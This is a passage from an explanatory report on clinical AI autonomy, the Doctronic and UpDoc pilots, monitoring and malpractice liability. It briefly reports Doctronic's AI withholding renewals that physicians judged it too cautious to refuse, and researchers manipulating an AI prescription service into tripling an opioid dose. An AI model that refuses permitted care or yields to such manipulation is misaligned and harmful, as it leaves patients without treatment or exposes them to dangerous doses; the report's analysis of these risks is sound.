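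Communication between the two levels is currently the weakest part of monitoring. If one hospital discovers that an update has made the detector miss small bleeds, it may tell the manufacturer and switch the tool off. The other 49 hospitals will keep using it until the manufacturer acts or they find the same fault. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and anonymously to independent organisations. Anonymity should encourage reporting, but reports must still name the product and version so that other hospitals know which software to check.

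## Letting AI act without review of each case

When a faulty update makes a detector miss brain bleeds, a radiologist who reads the same scans can still catch some of them. Patients lose that protection if the software acts on its own result. A delegated action is one that an AI carries out without a clinician authorizing that particular case. It differs from advice, which a clinician has to turn into an action, and from a prepared order, which has no effect until a clinician approves it.

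### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale from A0 to A4. Bob's X-ray software could in principle work at any level:

| Level | Name | What Bob's software would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Informational support | Show the hospital's guideline on COVID-19 |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend an antiviral drug for this patient |
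| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Write the prescription and send it once Bob authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Send the prescription itself if the patient meets fixed criteria |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the treatment for days, changing it as the illness develops |

Liu and Liu stress the boundaries on either side of A2. The action-enablement boundary separates A1 from A2, where the AI begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. At A1, Bob has to write the prescription himself, so he thinks about the drug and dose at least briefly. At A2, he could send a wrong dose to the pharmacy with one click, so Liu and Liu require his authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3, where the AI acts without that authorization.

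"Informed" is a demanding condition. The night-shift radiologist who approves 40 draft reports at a glance is nominally working at A2, but those patients are little better protected than they would be at A3.

A level applies to a task in a particular workflow, so the same product can be at A2 in one hospital and A3 in another. Liu and Liu also propose two documents for each deployment. One records what the AI may do and under what conditions, like the rules on what a nurse may do. The other sets out the evidence that justifies this authority and the risks that remain. They regard greater autonomy as optional. They also acknowledge that whether different people would assign the same system to the same level still needs testing.

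### Three systems

By these definitions, two of the following systems are at A3 and the third is due to reach it.

| | Retinopathy screening | UpDoc | Doctronic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI may do | Decide from photographs whether a patient needs an eye specialist | Tell a patient how much insulin to take, within a clinician's plan | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
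| When it hands over | Suspected disease, or images it can't read | Glucose levels or symptoms covered by the clinician's safety rules | Complex or conflicting information, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |
| Who watches | Specialists see the patients it refers; nobody rechecks the rest until their next screening | The clinician, through a web portal | Doctronic's physicians, pharmacists and Utah's AI office |
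| Level | A3 | A3 | A2, then A3 in later phases |

### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. Channa, Wolf and Abramoff's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy* uses screening for this damage as its main example of AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight. Staff in a family doctor's clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

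The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company that makes it, had led a trial with 900 people in 10 primary care clinics. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it will miss about 13 of them and send about 84 people without it to a specialist. Retinopathy usually advances slowly, so many of the 13 could still be detected at a screening a year later, unless the software misses the same eyes again.

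The trial compared the software with expert readings of more detailed images, so it shows how often the software was right, but not whether a doctor examining the same patients would have done better.

### UpDoc

UpDoc manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. For example, the rule might add 2 units every three days while morning glucose is above 130 mg/dL, up to 40 units. The patient sends readings by voice, text or connected meter, and the software calculates the dose. The clinician has authorised the rule for this patient but not each dose, which puts UpDoc at A3. Four health systems, including Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic, are introducing it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*.

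With a fixed rule, the same readings always produce the same dose, but errors can still occur in the conversation. If the software records "150" when the patient says "115", it will raise a dose that should have stayed the same, though never above the clinician's maximum.

HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) repeats the company's statement that UpDoc is the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to include LLMs that talk to patients. This seems to contradict Mesko's September count, which found no LLM among the AI devices on the FDA's list. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* may explain why, because it describes a "conversation service" without mentioning a language model.

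The evidence behind the clearance is thin. The FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin program, and its summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", although the company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the software safely. A 2023 Stanford trial provides better evidence of benefits, but it tested an earlier voice assistant, and its researchers included Sharif Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive. The typical patient with the assistant reached the right insulin dose in 15 days, while the typical patient in usual care had not reached it after eight weeks. The trial had only 32 patients, far too few to show how often such a system causes serious harm.

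### Doctronic

Doctronic renews prescriptions through a chatbot. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but a routine renewal can involve a dangerous drug. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them.

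Utah waived some of its rules for the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
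- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The move from A2 to A3 happens between the first two phases and requires no software change. In July 2026, the company expected to make renewals fully automatic soon, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, a physician was still approving each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without doctors therefore describe what the company plans to do more than what it has done so far.

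Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI held back, Origo adds, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and found it too cautious in 31%. For 1,000 requests, those rates would give:

| | Physician agrees | Physician disagrees |
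| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI holds back | 193 | 87 |

Without review, all 65 disputed renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. These renewals were not necessarily mistakes, since one doctor may want a blood test that another considers unnecessary. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and seeing the AI's recommendation may have influenced them. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

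The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the second phase begins.

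### Authority earned by evidence

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026, under which an AI has to earn its authority through evidence, offers a way to judge such a step. Kallur lists its four topics, which apply to Doctronic as follows:

- **Function.** What does the AI do, for whom and where? Doctronic renews listed drugs online for Utah residents with chronic conditions.
- **Evidence and risk.** What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? The evidence so far is mostly agreement with physicians. A failure could mean a rash or, with apixaban, a fatal bleed.
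- **Authority and oversight.** What may it do, and under what conditions? Doctronic may renew a drug but not change the dose, and physicians review fewer cases in each phase.
- **Accountability.** Who answers for the outcome? The AMA wants this to depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The AMA wants clinicians to regularly revisit evidence and oversight, so an AI can lose authority as well as gain it. But according to Kallur, the framework sets no standard that an AI must meet to gain authority, so the term "earned" means little.

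Utah has set a minimum rate of physician agreement for a newer pilot, Nolla Health's app, which prescribes creams and gels for acne, including to patients who have never used them. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", cases in which the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's list includes far more dangerous drugs, but its agreement uses physician agreement as a benchmark without setting a minimum, and its 91% rate would fail Nolla's test.

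Other American Medical Association (AMA) positions leave less room for delegation. In March 2026 the physician Roxanne Tyroch introduced a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, in the association's section for private practice physicians. It asks the AMA to write two model laws. One would declare that AI will not replace physicians in prescribing or managing care, and the other would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to hold independent licences. The resolution cites a bill in Congress that would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs.

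This proposed law was stricter than the principle that AMA delegates adopted in June, which accepts some autonomy within a physician-led team. UpDoc could probably operate under either, because a clinician sets the plan. Doctronic's final phase would conflict with the proposed law and perhaps with the June principle.

An existing AMA policy, reprinted with the resolution, creates a different problem for eye screening. Under the policy, a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be able to override the AI, and this person must be a physician who could provide the same service without it. Most family doctors can't grade a retina reliably, so the clinic would need an eye specialist, and it uses the AI because it doesn't have one.

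### Rare cases

The argument for delegation assumes that the AI is at least as good as the clinician on a well-defined task, that reviewing each output adds little or does harm, and that monitoring many cases together catches the failures that matter. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) favour letting AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. The *JAMA* viewpoint that predicted better care from AI alone also forecasts that AI will be ready for "maybe many" real clinical workflows by 2030, according to TechTarget.

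Good average performance is the easiest thing to show, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a company study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs, and 500 visits would probably include few patients with any given rare complication.

Even if none of *n* patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, that is 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000. Nolla's rule on hard stops is also limited by small numbers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. If ten of those patients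 ought to trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing up to a quarter of such cases.

Supporters can reply that clinicians have the same problem. A family doctor may see a particular drug reaction once in a career, and nobody requires proof that the doctor would recognise it. Supporters can also limit the AI to tasks where mistakes do little harm. This works well for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but less well for apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

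Handing over difficult cases also helps, but only if something triggers the handover. UpDoc can respond to a glucose reading below a threshold the clinician has set. Doctronic often depends on a patient mentioning a symptom and the chatbot recognising that it matters. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash at a renewal visit, where a doctor would consider whether the drug was the cause.

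### Errors that repeat

There is good evidence that reviewing each output can do harm. If the AI is rarely wrong, the drawbacks of checking can outweigh the benefits, and doctors in experiments often rejected correct advice. Doctronic's published figures do not show whether review helped there, because they count disagreements rather than patient outcomes.

An AI's errors are correlated, so the value of a check depends on more than the case being checked. Doctors have different blind spots, so one doctor's mistake usually affects only that doctor's patients, but a flaw in an AI can affect every similar patient at once. A reviewer who catches one such error can prevent the rest.

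Suppose a faulty update makes a renewal program overlook a dangerous drug interaction in 10 patients a day. If doctors only glance at each renewal and catch one in ten of these errors, they will on average catch the first within a day. Counting only the errors corrected would make this review look almost useless, even though it would reveal the fault quickly.

Doctors can also detect a fault without reviewing every renewal. If they carefully check a random tenth of renewals and catch half of the errors they see, they will catch one error in 20 and find the fault in about two days. This takes much less work than full review, but they have to check the sample the same day. With a monthly review, as Doctronic plans for its final phase, up to 300 patients could get the dangerous combination before the review. Developers can also release an update to a few patients before everyone else.

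A trick that manipulates an AI once may work for anyone who learns it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) describes researchers who got an AI prescription service to triple an opioid dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic, but states that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. A fixed ban protects against this kind of manipulation better than a chatbot's judgement does.

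### Failures that nobody sees

Monitoring works only if failures are recorded. Suppose a patient on apixaban has been losing weight and bruising easily, answers "no" to a question about side effects, and gets a renewal. If the patient later goes to hospital with a bleed, Doctronic may never hear of it, and its agreement requires it to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware".

The American College of Physicians makes the related objection that a refill request may be a chance to discover a worsening condition. If reviewers see only what the chatbot has collected, they and the AI may approve the same incomplete record, so their agreement can't measure how often such chances are missed.

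The best reply is that clinicians also often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic's proposal points out. A chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may collect more information than a doctor who simply approves the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has heard anecdotes of more thorough histories but does not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Its separate *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Access would help with past diagnoses, but not with signs nobody has recorded, such as a bruise.

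How well monitoring can replace a clinician therefore depends on the task. A wrong insulin dose often shows up in the patient's glucose readings within days, whereas a missed case of retinopathy may not become apparent for years. For renewals, the state could require Doctronic to contact patients after a few weeks and to match its records with hospital admissions. Without such checks, the third premise is weak for the riskier drugs on the list.

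### Places without specialists

In many places the alternative to an AI is no care. In the *Los Angeles Times* article, an emergency physician who has joined a company in this field argues that cost and doctor shortages leave Americans "choosing between AI and nothing". For those patients, an AI that is somewhat worse than a specialist could still be a large improvement.

The argument applies well to eye screening. Suppose 100 people in a district have retinopathy that needs treatment, but only 40 ever see a specialist. A specialist who detects 95% of cases would find 38. An AI in the family clinic examines all 100 and flags 87, but those patients still have to reach the specialist. If 64% of them do, 56 people get a diagnosis they can act on. If only 40% do, 35 people get one, fewer than the 38 found without the AI.

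The ACCESS trial, which Channa, Wolf and Abramoff worked on, suggests that letting AI act without review of each case can have good results. It assigned 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening during a clinic visit or to referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, compared with 22% of those referred, partly because the AI group did not have to go anywhere else. More importantly, 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist, although this was only 16 of 25 people. An expert panel in Nichol (2026) recommends that trials of autonomous AI examine access to later care as well as accuracy.

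The case is weaker for Doctronic. It can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, so it cannot help people who have never been diagnosed. Its patients also have an alternative, since the company advertises video visits with a physician for $39 in its proposal. An AI renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Saving $35 and avoiding a wait may well keep some people on their blood pressure tablets, but that is a smaller benefit than providing care to people who had none.

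Poorer patients could also end up with AI as their only care while others keep their doctors. Gupta, writing in the Hindustan Times, warns India against this and proposes automating low-risk administration first, then adding clinical tasks only after testing on Indian patients. Some people will go without care during that testing. A long delay is hard to justify for retinal screening, where a clinic can refer the patients the AI flags. It is easier to justify for an AI that manages heart failure in a district with no hospital, because nobody there could take over its difficult cases.

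## Responsibility when AI advice is followed or overridden

With most clinical AI, a doctor still decides whether to act on the output. If the patient is then harmed, the doctor may be morally, professionally or legally responsible, but one kind of responsibility does not always imply the others. For example, they may differ for a radiologist who has 90 scans to read in one night, approves an AI-drafted report at a glance and misses a brain bleed.

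Moral responsibility is about whether the radiologist deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. Nobody could have read all 90 scans properly, so the managers who planned the shift may deserve more of the blame.

Professional duty is what licensing bodies and medical codes expect of doctors. A radiologist who signs reports without reading them may breach it even if every report is right. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI, according to Sánchez. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group in October 2026 to start drafting recommendations on clinical AI, KFF reports.

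Legal liability means having to pay compensation. A patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. Someone can be liable without being to blame. For example, a hospital usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

### The standard of care in four cases

Courts decide whether a doctor breached the duty by applying the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines this as what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. It applies to AI advice as follows:

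| AI's advice | Doctor | What a court would ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Follows it | Usually nothing, since the advice caused no harm |
| Wrong | Follows it | Would a competent doctor have noticed the error? |
| Right | Overrides it | Did the doctor have a good enough reason at the time? |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Usually nothing, since the doctor prevented the harm |

Under this standard, a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. If the AI misses a faint bleed that most radiologists would also miss, a radiologist who agrees with it is probably not negligent. But the AI's mistake does not excuse a radiologist who misses an obvious bleed.

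Overriding correct advice is harder to judge, especially if the AI is usually more accurate than doctors. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on UK law, argues that refusing to defer to such an AI is not automatically negligent, because its reliability in real clinics may be uncertain and because the legal standard depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on. An opaque system can make its advice hard to understand and act on. The argument is convincing when the doctor has information about the patient that the AI lacks, but less so when both have the same scan and the doctor can give no reason for disagreeing.

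A doctor may also choose not to use AI. Sánchez notes that its use is not yet customary, so declining to use it is not yet negligent. But *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that diagnosis with AI may eventually become the standard, and working without it could then breach the duty of care.

### How people judge the doctor

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, so researchers have studied liability by describing invented cases to people who could serve on a jury. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every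 version, the dose the doctor chose harmed the patient. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added Germans. American juries weigh the testimony of experts whom each side hires, but German judges rely heavily on experts appointed by the court, so the researchers also asked German physicians. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

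| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

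Americans judged the same dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it. The AI's recommendation raised ratings by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by 0.42 points in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the advantage of following AI would grow as its use became more common. The effect was instead smaller in the later study, though the two studies recruited people through different companies. When the AI advised the unusual dose, doctors who gave the standard one were judged no more favourably than those who followed the advice.

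These studies concern a treatment choice. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested missed diagnoses, in an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. They told 652 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 others about one who had missed lung cancer. Participants read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient:

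| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors sided against a radiologist who overrode a correct AI flag more often than against one who had no AI, by 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, this helped the radiologist little unless jurors also learned the AI's error rate. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms removed the penalty in the bleed case, but in the cancer case the improvement was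 small enough to be due to chance.

Some penalty for ignoring a correct flag is reasonable. If half of the AI's flags are correct, a flag is a strong reason to look again, and a radiologist who ignores it has been less careful than one who had no warning. But jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right, not the false alarms the same radiologist correctly dismissed. They also know where the abnormality is. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is hard to convince a jury to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out.

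The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects whether people side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient who received a clot-dissolving drug after a radiologist had dismissed the AI's correct warning of a bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of forming an independent opinion first.

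None of these participants heard opposing experts or deliberated with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The differences between versions of a case are more informative. They matter even to doctors who never go to trial, because lawyers settle cases based on what they think a jury would do.

### The pressure to agree

A doctor who knows about these results may follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose that, after considering the AI's recommendation, a doctor still believes their own choice is right for 55 of 100 similar patients and the AI's for the other 45. Overriding the AI would therefore harm 45 patients, and following it would harm 55. If every harmed patient sued and juries decided as in the brain bleed experiment:

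cases lost after overriding = 45 × 0.729 ≈ 33

cases lost after following = 55 × 0.50 ≈ 28

Following the AI would harm ten more patients but lose the doctor five fewer cases. On these figures, it is the legally safer choice for any doctor who is less than 59% sure of their own judgement:

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.50) = 0.59

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates would make both choices safer for the doctor (48.8% and 34% instead of 72.9% and 50%), but the threshold would still be 59%. If the doctor first read the scan without the AI, 52.9% would replace 72.9% and the threshold would fall to 51%. This rough calculation combines separate experiments and applies results about missed bleeds to other decisions, but it suggests that the pressure mainly affects close calls, in which following the AI harms patients less.

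The pressure to order extra tests may be stronger, because patients don't seem to mind them. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a scan had found a nodule in their lung. In one version, the AI estimated the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% and recommended immediate further imaging, while the radiologist estimated it at 1% to 2% and recommended another scan in six months. Only 48% of participants chose to wait, compared with 63% when the radiologist and the AI both advised waiting. Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the AI alone recommended immediate imaging, at 6.8 out of 10 instead of about 7.5. Their ratings did not fall when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

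Nobody in this experiment had come to harm, so hindsight can't explain the result. A radiologist who wants to avoid both complaints and lawsuits will therefore tend to order the test, as in the *BMJ*'s thyroid nodule example. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird points out that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises health care costs for everyone else.

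### Clinician, hospital and manufacturer

Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Patients can also bring legal claims against hospitals and manufacturers, but on different grounds.

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its employees'. A patient might argue that the hospital bought a detector without testing it, gave staff no training or kept using it after learning that an update had made it worse. Good monitoring helps a hospital prevent such failures, but it also creates evidence that the hospital knew about them.

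In the United States, manufacturers can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, but patients suing over software face several obstacles. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of devices that passed the FDA's strictest form of review. That last obstacle affects few AI devices, because nearly all came through the FDA's 510(k) route, which usually doesn't block these claims.

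Contracts can also protect a manufacturer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that followed the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, such licences will protect manufacturers even when the doctor had little chance of catching the error.

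Other cases are still in progress. Two patients had strokes after sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system to which Acclarent had added AI. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, a Texas appeals court refused in September 2026 to let Acclarent keep parts of some documents hidden. The court did not decide whether the system caused either injury, and Acclarent's owner says there is no evidence that the AI did. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, Sánchez reports.

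European patients will soon find it easier to get compensation from manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects introduced by their own updates.

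Under the directive, in sharp contrast to the Alabama ruling, a doctor's failure to catch a defect does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, and a contract can't remove that liability. Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

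Even under the new directive, an AI's mistake doesn't prove that the product is defective. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% will miss one bleed in ten even when it works as advertised. If a missed bleed was also too faint for a competent radiologist to see, the patient may have no valid claim against anyone.

No court appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for overriding an AI that is usually more accurate, or for not using one. Nor has any court settled who pays when an AI acts on its own authority, as Doctronic's software would in its later phases. Rulings may take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports Berlin's finding that, in the Chicago area, the first lawsuit over CT came eight years after its introduction and the first over MRI came four years after its introduction.

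### Whether doctors should answer for errors they could not detect

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA argues that doctors often have no way to find the error. A triage program may underestimate how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing, or a recommendation may look plausible but rest on an outdated diagnosis. Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a similar objection to clinician review in their *BMJ* paper.

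Punishing people for harm they could not have prevented seems unfair and does little for safety. Suing the manufacturer might get a faulty triage program fixed, but suing the doctor won't. The argument against holding doctors liable is strongest when the hospital requires them to use the tool, and the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be liable for harm in those cases.

However, negligence law already excuses errors that no competent doctor would have noticed. A new liability shield would therefore have two main effects. It would spare doctors the cost and fear of lawsuits they should win, which is a real benefit given how mock jurors behaved. But it could also protect doctors who should have noticed the error, if the only legal test were whether they had used the tool as intended.

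The argument against shielding doctors from liability is that they may check AI advice less carefully. Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable are less prone to automation bias, which supports this argument, but nobody has tested it by changing doctors' actual liability. The doctor is also often the last person who can stop a wrong drug from reaching the patient, and may be the only one who has seen the patient.

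The legal protection that the AMA seeks for doctors who reject AI advice would also cover those who choose not to use an AI tool, according to NewsBreak. Such a law would reduce the pressure to agree with AI, but a literal version of it could leave some harmed patients without compensation. If a doctor carelessly overrides a correct warning, the patient has no claim against the manufacturer, because the AI was not defective, and would have none against the doctor if the doctor is immune. Under a better law, disagreeing with an AI would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but doctors would still be liable for disagreeing carelessly.

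### Shared liability, safe harbours and written reasons

Under shared liability, each party pays for its part in the harm. Suppose a faulty AI update caused a missed bleed, the hospital had ignored a warning about the update, and the radiologist barely looked at the scan. A court might assign 50% of the damages to the manufacturer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the radiologist. This gives each party a reason to improve what it controls, and fits the AMA's principle that accountability should follow authority, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer, while another 41% expected the radiologist to bear it.

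Working out the shares can make lawsuits slower and more expensive. Contracts can also undo the division. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses. If the hospital in the example had signed one, it could end up paying 80%.

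A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. One might protect doctors who follow a validated tool on the kinds of patients it was validated for. This would make the law more predictable, and AMA survey respondents ranked clear liability frameworks as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI. But a safe harbour that protects only doctors who follow the advice would make over-reliance worse. In the earlier calculation, the chance of losing a case after following the AI would fall from 50% to zero, so following it would be legally safer even if the doctor was sure the advice was wrong.

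A safe harbour should therefore exclude errors that the doctor noticed or should have noticed. It should also apply only to a particular version of the tool and end if monitoring shows it has got worse. With these limits it would be close to ordinary negligence law, but doctors would at least know in advance which tools they could reasonably rely on.

No new law is needed for clinicians to record why they followed or overrode AI advice. Sánchez supports a recommendation by Daniel Sokol, who writes on medical ethics and law, that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice other than that the AI gave it, and should record that reason. A radiologist might write: "AI flagged a bleed. Bright area is calcium, unchanged since last year's scan." Such a note takes seconds to write, helps other doctors and gives the hospital something to check when it investigates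 a tool.

But if doctors have to give reasons only when they override the AI, tired doctors will find it easier to agree. A fairer rule would require a reason whenever the doctor's first judgement differed from the AI's, whichever the doctor followed. In the example of the 200 X-rays, that would mean 40 short notes. The notes could be used against the doctor in court, but a doctor with a good reason is probably better off having written it down.

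None of these remedies helps a patient whose injury was nobody's fault. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* recommends combining standards and investigation with compensation. A fund paid for by a small charge on each use of an AI tool could compensate a patient whose bleed was missed by both a properly working AI detector and a careful radiologist. The fund would need independent investigators, because paying claims without finding out what went wrong would give nobody a reason to improve.

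### What patients are owed

Most American adults want to know when their providers use AI, but their legal rights to be told are limited and vary by state. Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients since September 2025. California requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A patient may never learn that AI drafted a message, even if the review took only seconds. KFF cites a count of 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026, with disclosure among the most common subjects.

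The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The right applies only to a specific list of uses, which includes emergency triage systems but not most diagnostic software.

Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* that AMA delegates want doctors to be told whenever AI plays a part in care. The delegates also hold that a company's intellectual property does not override a patient's right to transparency. Doctors can't tell patients about AI they don't know about, so disclosure has to start with the vendor and the hospital.

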